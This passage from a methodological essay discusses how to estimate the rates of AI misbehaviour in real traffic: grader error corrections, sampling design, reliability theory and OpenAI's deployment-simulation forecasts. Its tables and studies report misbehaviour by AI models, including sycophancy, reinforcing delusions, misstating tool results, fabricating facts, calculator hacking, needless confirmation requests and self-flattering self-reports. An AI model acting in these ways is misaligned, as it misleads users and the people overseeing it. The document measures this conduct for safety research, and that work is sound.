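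A sample from one week describes only that week. If the behaviour rate was 2% before a change to the system prompt and 6% afterwards, and traffic was steady, a sample spread evenly over equal periods before and after will give about 4%. That is the correct rate for the whole period, even though the model didn't have a 4% rate on any day. To see the change, the investigator needs to record the date, model version and system prompt with each output. Even then, other things may have changed along with the model, as they may have in METR's Claude Code sample, which covered time before and after a release.

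### Asking the model or grading it

ESM relies on participants to report on themselves, and an investigator could likewise ask a model how often it flatters people or gives in to pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether such answers would be useful. They ran 12 models from six companies through nine behavioural evaluations and measured how often each behaviour occurred under different conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed, across different academic subjects. They then asked each model to predict its own rates.

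When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04 on average). When the researchers showed them the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. A model's description of itself seems to draw on a general idea of how AI systems behave and to contain little information about that model in particular.

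The answers were also too favourable. When models predicted rates of harmful behaviour from a description, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in frontier models, though their data could not rule out a small one.

These predictions are more like answers to a questionnaire about general habits than an ESM report, because the model had to estimate a rate across many situations. A model might do better at labelling a reply it has just written, but the study did not test this. The reply is on record, though, so someone else can label it instead.

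That grader is now usually another model. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 with a separate prompt for each misbehaviour, and each grader labelled only the last reply in a conversation. A grader from the same company as the model under study may share some of its blind spots, so people need to check a sample of the grader's labels.

People don't always agree either. OpenAI found that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. The Chicago coders agreed more often, but they were only sorting everyday activities. Because clinicians disagree, no grader can match all of them, and the "true" rate of these behaviours depends partly on whose judgement the investigator adopts.

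Records of an agent's actions can help investigators check a classifier's labels. Like the heart monitors in the Chicago research, they provide evidence other than another opinion. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier's labels with telemetry, the software's automatic record of events. More than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes. This figure measures how often a positive label was right, but not how many code changes the classifier missed.

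### False alarms

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean outputs that it doesn't flag. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 outputs, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% will flag nine of the 10 real cases. It will also flag 0.1% of the 99,990 clean outputs, or about 100. Only about one in 12 of the 109 flags is real, so an investigator who counts them all might report a rate nearly 11 times the true one.

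OpenAI makes the same point about its mental health figures by comparing them to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A larger sample doesn't help, since a million outputs would produce about 1,090 flags and the same wrong rate.

There is a standard correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Let R be the true rate, F the share of outputs that the grader flags, s its sensitivity and c its specificity. Flags come from real cases and from mistakes, so

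F = sR + (1 − c)(1 − R)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same relationship and solves it for the true rate:

R = (F + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, F is 0.0010899. The top of the fraction is 0.0000899 and the bottom is 0.899, so the result is 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000. The correction recovers the true rate only because the example supplies the exact sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that in practice, investigators have to estimate both from a calibration set, a collection of outputs whose correct labels they know. Here is how a small error in the estimated specificity changes the result for the same 109 flags.

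| Specificity the investigator assumes | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 66 |
| 99.91% | 21 |
| 99.90% (correct) | 10 |
| 99.89% | −1 |
| 99.85% | −46 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point doubles the corrected rate or makes it negative, which is impossible. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If the investigator assumes a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate is still about 11.

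People would have to check about 100,000 clean outputs to estimate this specificity with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points. If they could check that many, they would not need the grader, because 100,000 randomly chosen outputs would contain about 10 real cases, which they could count directly. It would take much less work to read the 109 flagged outputs, count the nine real cases and divide that number by the grader's sensitivity. This still requires an estimate of how many real cases the grader misses, and if the logs are private, nobody may have permission to read the flagged conversations.

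The correction is far more useful for common behaviours. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the grader correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Its false-positive rate was therefore 3.2%, but with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 9%. If such a grader flagged 30% of pairs, the corrected rate would be about 32%, or anywhere from 27% to 34% depending on where in that interval the true false-positive rate lies. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the correction would be meaningless if the grader flagged only 0.1% of pairs. To account for the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly resampled both the papers and the grader's estimated accuracy, so their intervals covered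 errors from both sources.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes a method that doesn't need the grader's sensitivity or specificity. People label part of the data by hand, and the investigator adjusts the rate they find using the difference between the grader's flag rate in the rest of the data and its flag rate in the hand-labelled part. This can work well with little hand-labelling when the behaviour is common. At a rate of 10 per 100,000, though, a random set of 1,000 hand-labelled outputs has about a 90% chance of containing no real case.

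All these corrections can fail if the grader's accuracy changes between the calibration set and the traffic. A grader that mislabels fiction as delusion will produce more false alarms in a month when people write more stories. The same paper notes that reusing one calibration for several models assumes the grader makes errors at the same rates on each. If a new model's writing style makes the grader raise more false alarms, the measured rate can rise even though the new model behaves no differently from the old one.

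A grader can also miss most of the failures it should find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for agents that handle transactions with customers, and found that it detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one deployment it flagged nothing. A flag rate near zero from such a grader is almost no evidence of the true failure rate, because a flawless agent and a fairly bad one could both produce it.

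If the grader flagged one output in 10 with no false alarms, the paper's illustrative correction would put the true rate between 29% and 56%. The paper warns against taking that range literally because it measured sensitivity per pattern of failure, while the correction needs sensitivity per turn. Mixing the two units can make the corrected rate wrong even when each number is right.

### What the rates in *Who's in Charge?* mean

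Rates below one in 1,000 are common in studies of real traffic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that might leave people less in control of their own lives. They defined three kinds of potential harm: distorting someone's beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the AI's, and taking over actions that ought to express their own values. They rated each kind as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion that the government was after them, for example, counted as severe distortion of reality. The researchers call these harms "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the person went on to believe or do.

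The researchers drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from consumer use of Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one. In a separate sample from the same week, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for 62% of use, Haiku 4.5 for 22% and Opus 4.5 for 13%, so the results describe the service as a whole rather than any one model.

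Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred at least once in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. In 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. They note that people often don't return to describe what happened, so that figure is probably too low.

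The interval is narrow because the sample is very large, but it accounts only for sampling error, not the grader's mistakes. To check the grader, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales (the three kinds of harm and four risk factors, such as vulnerability), giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched these ratings exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The conversations were all in English and came from those that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, with extra ones that an earlier classifier had labeled severe.

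Agreement within one level counts "severe" as a match for "moderate", but the 0.076% depends on telling those two apart. The check is also far too small for such a rare outcome. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, which is 1.03% of those that passed the first screening. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated that share as severe, the whole figure could consist of false positives. A check of 50 conversations can't rule that out, since even a perfect score on 50 non-severe ones would be compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 6%.

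It is very unlikely that every case was a false alarm. The summaries describe users with elaborate theories of persecution and replies from Claude such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". But there is direct evidence that some were. One risk factor was treating the AI as an authority, but the second most common pattern among the conversations flagged for it was users making Claude call them "Master", which is the reverse. Sharma and colleagues say that their classifiers are imperfect and that readers should not treat the rates as precise.

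The first screening also missed some real cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it discarded 11.7% of those that the full grader scored as moderate or severe for at least one of the three harms. If it missed the same share of severe distortions of reality in ordinary traffic, the actual rate would be about 0.086% rather than 0.076%. This adjustment may be wrong because the two sets of conversations clearly differed. The screening discarded 78% of the user-rated conversations and 93% of the ordinary ones.

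The differences between subjects are more convincing than the overall rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Grading errors could explain some of that gap, especially since the screener discarded purely technical work before Opus 4.5 could rate it. But they could explain all of it only if they were much more common in one subject than in the other.

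The researchers also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The rate of moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't be the whole explanation. But the sampling frame included only conversations that users chose to rate. If better models gave users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, emotional conversations would make up a larger share of the rated conversations even if they were no more common in use.

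In an OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 turns. That is about a fifteenth of the 76 per 100,000 conversations (0.076%) in the other study, but the units differ, and a conversation can contain hundreds of turns. The studies also used different definitions, graders and exclusions, so the gap is no evidence that either company's model is safer.

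## What repetition corrects and what it leaves wrong

An investigator can repeat a measurement by running the same prompt again, drawing another conversation, taking more turns from the same user or sampling in another week. Each kind reduces some sources of error but not others. The margin of error calculated from a million outputs may therefore be far too small, or may apply to a different quantity from the one the investigator wanted to measure.

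### New contexts or more reruns

Suppose an investigator draws n contexts at random from real use and runs the deployed model r times in each. The variance of the estimated rate is

σ²(C)/n + σ²(E)/(nr)

The between-context variance, σ²(C), measures how much the chance of the behaviour differs from one context to another. The rerun variance, σ²(E), measures how much the outputs differ when the model reruns the same context. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is roughly how far the estimate is likely to be from the true rate by chance. Adding contexts shrinks both terms, but adding reruns shrinks only the rerun term.

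If a model invented references 70% of the time in one context out of seven and never in the other six, its overall rate would be 10%, with a between-context variance of 0.06 and a rerun variance of 0.03.

| Contexts | Runs of each | Total outputs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.077 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.025 |
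| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0095 |

With ten contexts run 100 times each, the standard error is 7.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. Taking one output from each of 1,000 different contexts reduces it to about one point. There is a 21% chance that none of the ten contexts is risky, in which case all 1,000 outputs will be clean. There is a 16% chance that three or more are risky, which would put the estimate at around 21% or higher.

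Reruns are more useful when contexts are expensive to prepare, for example because a doctor has to write each one. If preparing a context costs c times as much as running it once, the best number of runs per context is √(c × σ²(E)/σ²(C)). In this example, that is two runs when c is 8 and ten when c is 200. Drawing stored conversations costs little, so it is usually better to draw many and take one output from each.

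Reruns can also show whether a rate comes from chance or from differences between contexts. If the investigator runs 1,000 contexts twice each, about 70 should show the behaviour both times, 60 once and 870 not at all. The between-context variance is the share that showed it both times minus the square of the overall rate, or 0.07 − 0.10² = 0.06. A model with a 10% chance of inventing a reference in every context would do so both times in only about ten contexts. The investigator couldn't tell these two models apart by running each context once.

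### Where endless reruns lead

A benchmark has a fixed set of items, so averaging repeated runs brings the result closer to the model's average on that set. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 210 items are of the risky kind, or two in seven, compared with one in seven in real use. The model's average on the benchmark is 20%, double the rate in use. One run has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, and averaging 100 runs reduces it to 0.17 points, but the estimate stays close to 20%.

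The average squared error, measured from the rate in use, has two parts:

(B − R)² + σ²(E)/(nr)

B is the benchmark's own average, R is the rate in use, and σ²(E) is now the rerun variance for the benchmark's items. The difference B − R is the bias, which repetition does not change. In this example the bias is 10 points, so although 100 runs remove nearly all the noise, they reduce the typical error (the square root of the expression) only from 10.14 points to 10.00.

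Error bars on benchmark scores don't usually cover this bias. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger, unseen population of questions and gives formulas for the resulting uncertainty. NIST notes that the usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for that larger population but too large when the score describes only the questions in the benchmark. Both approaches are useful for comparing models, but if the benchmark has too many reading lists, the larger population it is assumed to represent has too many as well.

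A larger random sample of real use likewise can't correct for conversations missing from the logs or for a grader's false alarms.

### Many turns from the same users

A large sample of turns may contain less information than its size suggests, because turns from one user tend to be alike. Someone who keeps asking for obscure reading lists supplies many similar contexts. If every user contributes m turns, and ρ is the correlation between two turns from the same user, then the variance is larger than for independent turns by a factor of

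1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100,000 turns, 20 from each user, and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the sample gives the same precision as about 34,500 independent turns. For a behaviour with a rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.095. An investigator who ignored the correlation would report an interval about 40% too narrow.

Taking more turns from the same users soon adds little precision. These 100,000 turns came from 5,000 users, 20 from each. Taking 200 from each would produce a million turns, but they would give only as much precision as about 47,800 independent turns. No number of turns from those users could give more precision than a single turn from each of 50,000 users.

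Heavy users make the problem worse. When people contribute different numbers of turns, m in the formula becomes the average number of turns per user, weighted by each user's turns. In the earlier example, where one user supplied 910 of 1,000 turns and nine others supplied ten each, this average is 829. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 turns give about as much information as 12 independent ones.

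The same formula explains why rerunning ten contexts 100 times works so badly. The correlation between two runs of the same context is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.03), or two thirds. The factor is therefore 67, so the 1,000 outputs give about as much precision as 15 independent ones.

An investigator can get a realistic interval without knowing ρ by resampling whole users at random many times, keeping each person's turns together, and measuring how much the rate changes. This works well with thousands of users but poorly with ten.

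### Dividing the variance among its sources

*Reliability*, from Stanford University's AIMS Lab, describes a familiar problem in which a team ranks ten language models on a reasoning benchmark, and a colleague who repeats the evaluation the next day gets a different ranking. To decide what to repeat, the team needs to know how much of the variation comes from each source.

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 for psychological and educational tests. The investigator first decides what the measurement should distinguish, such as different deployed models, and then which conditions could reasonably have varied, such as contexts, occasions and reruns. A statistical model estimates how much of the variance in the results comes from each of these, alone and in combination.

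Suppose every model faces the same n contexts on each of k occasions, with r runs each time. The reliability of the resulting ranking, called the generalizability coefficient or G, is roughly

G = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MC)/n + σ²(MO)/k + σ²(E)/(nkr)]

σ²(M) is the variance between the models' long-run averages. σ²(MC) measures how far a change of context helps some models more than others, and σ²(MO) does the same for occasions. σ²(E) is again the rerun variance. A fuller version adds a term for effects that arise only with a particular combination of context and occasion. G is near 1 if a new set of contexts and occasions would produce almost the same ranking, and near 0 if the ranking is mostly noise. Reruns appear only in the last term, so they can't remove the variance due to contexts or occasions.

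The formula omits any source that affects all the models equally, because it doesn't change their order. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is true only if all the models face the same conditions. In real traffic, conditions differ between models. If one model gets more conversations about relationships than another, it may have a higher sycophancy rate even if the two would respond identically to the same users.

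The number of occasions sampled also matters when estimating a single model's rate. If the true rate varies from week to week with a standard deviation of two points, a sample from one week estimates the yearly rate with a standard error of at least two points, even if it includes millions of conversations. Spreading the sample over ten randomly chosen weeks would reduce this part of the error to about 0.6 points, provided the weeks vary independently.

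Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated data in which three language models grade 120 pieces of writing by learners of English. The grades should distinguish between the pieces of writing, and the conditions are the wording of the grading prompt, the grading model and the run. When one model used one prompt repeatedly, the median agreement between runs was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But if other prompts and models would have been equally acceptable, the reliability of one grade is only 0.74. Five runs raise it to 0.78, and Kishore's variance figures imply that unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.80. Four grades from two prompts and two models reach 0.88.

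Kishore had also made the simulated models favour long answers. On a scale of 0 to 5, they gave 0.23 points more than human graders did for each standard deviation of length. Averaging over four prompts and three models produced a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human grades, but neither figure revealed the bias. Since all three models shared it, averaging them couldn't remove it. The bias also inflated the reliability, because the calculation counted the effect of length as a real difference in quality.

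Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to real results from 22 agent benchmarks. When they treated each combination of model and harness as a single system, the reliability of the rankings was between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark. When they ranked the models themselves, regardless of harness, the reliability was between 0.15 and 0.84. Nine of the benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses each, and adding tasks doesn't increase that number. Even unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10.

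For a deployed model, the harness is part of what the investigator wants to measure, so the higher figures are the relevant ones. But they apply only to new tasks like those in the same benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings across different kinds of agent work from 0.44 to 0.75.

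Even a very large number of outputs can leave the reliability of a score uncertain. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, scored 60,112 outputs on four safety benchmarks from six models, used both directly and through three kinds of agent software. The estimated reliability of an overall safety score was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The estimate used only five models because the sixth had no valid results on one benchmark. Five models are too few to estimate how much models in general differ, and collecting more outputs from the same five would hardly help.

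The number of reruns needed also depends on how much the things being compared differ. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed studies that asked models to recommend brands and counted the brands in each answer. With five runs per question, the reliability was 0.96 for 250 different questions but only 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.52) for five versions of one question about gifts. The number of brands varied widely across the 250 questions, so a few runs were enough to distinguish them. It varied much less across the five versions, and random variation largely hid the differences. Żatuchin originally recommended fixed numbers of runs, but withdrew that advice after finding that the calculations rested on synthetic data, and now recommends a pilot study to estimate the variances.

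### How much context changes a model's behaviour

If context made little difference to models, ten contexts would be nearly as good as 1,000. Several studies have deliberately varied the context to measure its effect, though none used a random sample of real conversations.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of options and varied the task in which the models chose between them. The model might be writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or answering the question with no task at all. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six qualities, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. The researchers then compared each model's choices on a single quality between two tasks at a time. In 37% of 300 such comparisons, the choices differed by more than chance would explain.

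The researchers also reworded the prompt and changed the temperature for one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B. Changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, rewording the prompt in 10%, and changing the temperature in 5%. At the usual significance threshold, about 5% of comparisons would look significant by chance alone, so temperature had no detectable effect. These percentages show how often a difference was detectable, not how large it was.

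In a second experiment, the models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, such as saving 100 elephants or receiving a sum of money. The overall ranking of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the implied rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed more. For a typical pair, the rate was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another.

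In the country experiment, all five models leaned more towards richer countries when asked the question without a task than they did on average across the five conditions. Many benchmarks ask questions in this bare form, and rerunning them would only measure that one condition more precisely.

A model writing a video script may choose something only because it suits the format. Trhlik and colleagues accept that their results can't show whether the model's preferences changed or its guess about what the user wants did. The distinction matters for a theory of what models value, but not for a behaviour rate, which describes what users receive in either case.

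*PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a standard personality questionnaire to four models and two agent systems, first under neutral conditions and then in 12 imagined situations. Six of these were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as marriage or losing a job. The study collected 39,240 trait scores. Under neutral conditions, repeated tests gave nearly the same result. After an imagined divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60.

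These shifts probably overstate how much context affects ordinary behaviour. The researchers came close to asking for a change when they told the model to immerse itself in the situation, said that the place and event might influence its reactions, and showed it its previous scores. The answers are also self-reports, and models predict their own behaviour poorly. Repeated tests gave stable results partly because the researchers reran any set that did not agree closely enough.

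Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, asked models to choose between courses of action rather than describe themselves. Each scenario presented a problem a police officer might face and offered six reasonable responses, each written to reflect a different personality trait. The researchers also gave the model a persona, such as a tough officer or a careful problem solver, with a detailed life history. Most of the results come from Gemma-3-4b, a small model from Google.

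The scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variance in the choices, and the persona for 3.8%. The remaining 57.3% probably isn't mostly random, since repeated runs gave nearly identical results. Much of it may come from personas responding differently to particular scenarios, which an average effect for each persona doesn't show.

The 3.8% is the share of variance between characters played by a model, not between different models. Gringras compared models and found that differences between them accounted for 1.5% of the variance in whether an output passed a safety test. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 15.1%, but each benchmark tests a different behaviour and has its own difficulty, so the 15.1% doesn't measure the effect of context on a single behaviour. Neither 3.8% nor 1.5% is comparable with the fifth to a third of the variance that lay between people in the Chicago studies,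 because all these shares depend on who or what took part, which situations the researchers chose and what they scored.

Large effects can also cancel out in an average. One of the set-ups Gringras tested splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. On a sycophancy benchmark, this made almost no difference on average across the models, but the share of answers free of sycophancy fell by 16.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Testing the models directly, however many times, would not have revealed either change.

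In the studies by Trhlik, Yost and their colleagues, changing the context affected results much more than running the same prompt again. This supports using a fixed budget to sample more contexts rather than more repeats. But the between-context variance in these experiments can't be used as an estimate of the variance in real traffic, because the researchers chose the contexts and weighted them equally. Users might spend nearly all their time in contexts where a model behaves much the same, or in a few where its behavior differs.

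### Patterns across situations

ESM researchers also use repetition to look for patterns, such as the situations in which a person feels happiest. The same approach can work for models. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) borrows an idea from personality psychology, that a trait is a recurring pattern of response across situations, even if the responses look different. A tendency to be agreeable might lead to reassurance in one conversation and compromise in another, a pattern that a single average can't describe.

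Anthropic's study of personal guidance in real use kept one conversation for each of about 639,000 users, which avoided correlated turns. It sorted the 37,657 guidance conversations into nine subjects. The most common were health and wellness (27%), work (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%).

The sycophancy rate was 9% overall, 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, and these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. About 4,500 conversations concerned relationships, so the 95% margin of error for that rate is about 1.3 points either way. Even if only 200 had concerned spirituality, the margin for the spirituality rate would be about seven points. A benchmark of a few dozen questions about personal guidance would probably have missed these differences or estimated them very imprecisely.

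The profile by subject is more useful than the average because few people have an average conversation. It also helps predict how the overall rate would change if people started using Claude differently, which the average alone can't do. For example, if relationships doubled from 12% to 24% of guidance conversations and the rate within each subject stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 11%.

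Anthropic also used the measurements to decide where to intervene. The researchers focused on relationships rather than spirituality because relationships produced more sycophantic conversations in total, although spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy.

The profile can't show why relationship conversations had a higher rate of sycophancy. Anthropic suggests that pushback is part of the reason. Users disagreed with Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other subjects, and conversations with pushback were twice as likely to include sycophancy.

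But the extra pushback alone can explain very little of the gap. If every subject had a sycophancy rate of 18% with pushback and 9% without it, the combined rate would be 10.9% for relationships and 10.4% for the other subjects, a difference of about half a point. The actual rates are 25% and about 7%, a difference of roughly 18 points. This calculation is rough, partly because the published figures are slightly inconsistent and imply an overall rate slightly above 10%, not 9%. Pushback could still matter more if Claude gives in to it especially often when the subject is relationships.

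The figures also don't prove that pushback causes sycophancy. The grader checked, among other things, whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude could fail that check only if the user challenged it. Part of the difference between 18% and 9% may therefore come from how sycophancy was defined. Users who want reassurance may also push back more often, and Claude may give them more reassurance whether or not they push back.

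The gap between subjects could have other explanations. In a conversation about a relationship, Claude usually gets only one side of the story. The grader might be more likely to label sympathy as sycophancy when the subject is a quarrel than when it is a pension. People who ask about relationships may also differ from those who ask about work, and because Anthropic kept only one conversation per user, it couldn't compare the same person's conversations on both subjects. If Claude.ai was running several models at the time, as it had been in December 2025, some might have been more common in one subject than another.

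Sampling ten million conversations instead of one million would narrow the margin of error around the 25% without showing which of these explanations is right. To test the effect of pushback, a researcher could take a set of conversations about relationships, add an objection from the user to a randomly chosen half, and compare Claude's next replies in the two halves. Repetition would help there, because the halves would differ only by the objection and by chance, and using more conversations reduces the differences due to chance.

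Anthropic used the patterns of pushback it had found to write training scenarios for later models. In tests on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to the new scenarios, since many things change between models. The tests used real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. This selection favours a new model, because a model with the same overall rate might fail in different conversations. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't mean the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations has fallen to 12.5%.

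An investigator who divides a sample into 100 small groups and tests each against the rest at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five to stand out by chance. The best check is a fresh random sample, because a chance difference is unlikely to appear again in the same group, although a difference caused by the grader's mistakes would reappear every time.

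## Forecasting a new model's behaviour by replaying real conversations

Before releasing a model, a company usually wants to know how it will behave, but an unreleased model has no real use to sample. Benchmarks can be run before release, but their mix of tasks doesn't match the mix in real use.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested a way round this called deployment simulation. They took a random sample of people's conversations with an existing model and had the new model write the next reply in each. They used the rate of a behaviour in those replies to forecast its rate after release, and OpenAI can later check the forecast against a sample of real traffic.

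### How a replay works

The investigators draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, called the prefix, and delete the rest. For example, if the message was someone's third and asked ChatGPT to check a calculation, the prefix contains all three of the user's messages and the old model's replies to the first two. The new model then answers the third message in software that imitates the real product.

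The investigators run an automated audit on the new replies to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. They add the important ones to their list, write a grader prompt for each behaviour on the list and freeze the prompts. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast rate for that behaviour. If the company releases the model, the investigators run the same graders on a sample of its real traffic and compare the observed rates with the forecasts.

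Let P₀(x) be the share of context x in the use of the old model and P₁(x) its share in the use of the new one. If p₁(x) is the new model's chance of showing the behaviour in that context, then

forecast = Σₓ P₀(x) p₁(x)

rate after release = Σₓ P₁(x) p₁(x)

The forecast will be accurate if people bring similar contexts to both models and the replay reproduces p₁(x) faithfully. The new model also gets few clues that it is being tested, because the contexts come from real users. GPT-5.2 judged real and replayed conversations to be tests about equally often.

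The same graders label both the replays and the real traffic, so a good forecast doesn't prove that the rates are right. A grader that misses half of all cases will probably miss about half in both samples, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### Twenty behaviours in GPT-5.4

The study covered deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. Of its roughly 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 over two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 came from each of the others.

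The main test was to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 behaviours, using conversations with GPT-5.2. Eleven of the behaviours concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only in retrospect.

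Here are eight of the 20 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
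| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate for tool results more than tripled between the two models, and the forecast came within 5% of the new rate. The rate of fabricated facts was forecast to halve but rose by a fifth.

### Predicting rises and falls

The researchers compared deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier OpenAI models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used this set to assess models before release. The set covers nine of the content behaviours, which gives 27 changes to predict across the three releases after GPT-5. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of these 13 and Challenging Prompts for seven.

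That gap depends on five cases covering only two behaviours, three on extremist content and two on help with violent wrongdoing. The two methods gave the same answer in the other eight. All four models had a failure rate of zero on the extremism prompts, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. That seems fair, since prompts that no model fails can't predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the scores are nine out of ten and seven out of ten.

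For the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance. Some of those changes may be little more than sampling noise, which no method could predict.

### How close the rates were

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours in each of three releases), the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, forecasting 2 when the true rate is 4 is as bad as forecasting 200 when it is 400. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7.

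The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000. With a range that wide, any method that separates common behaviours from rare ones will get a high correlation, and GPT-5.2's old rates do this too. For the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the old rates, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

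Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would forecast better than assuming that nothing changes. The results did not support this hypothesis. Simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

The score penalised a forecast more heavily the less probable it had made the number of cases the graders later found. To test the difference, the researchers assumed that the two methods were equally good, so each behaviour was equally likely to favour either one. They tried all of the roughly one million ways of swapping the winner and loser on some or all of the behaviours. About 66% favoured simulation at least as much as the real results did (p = 0.66).

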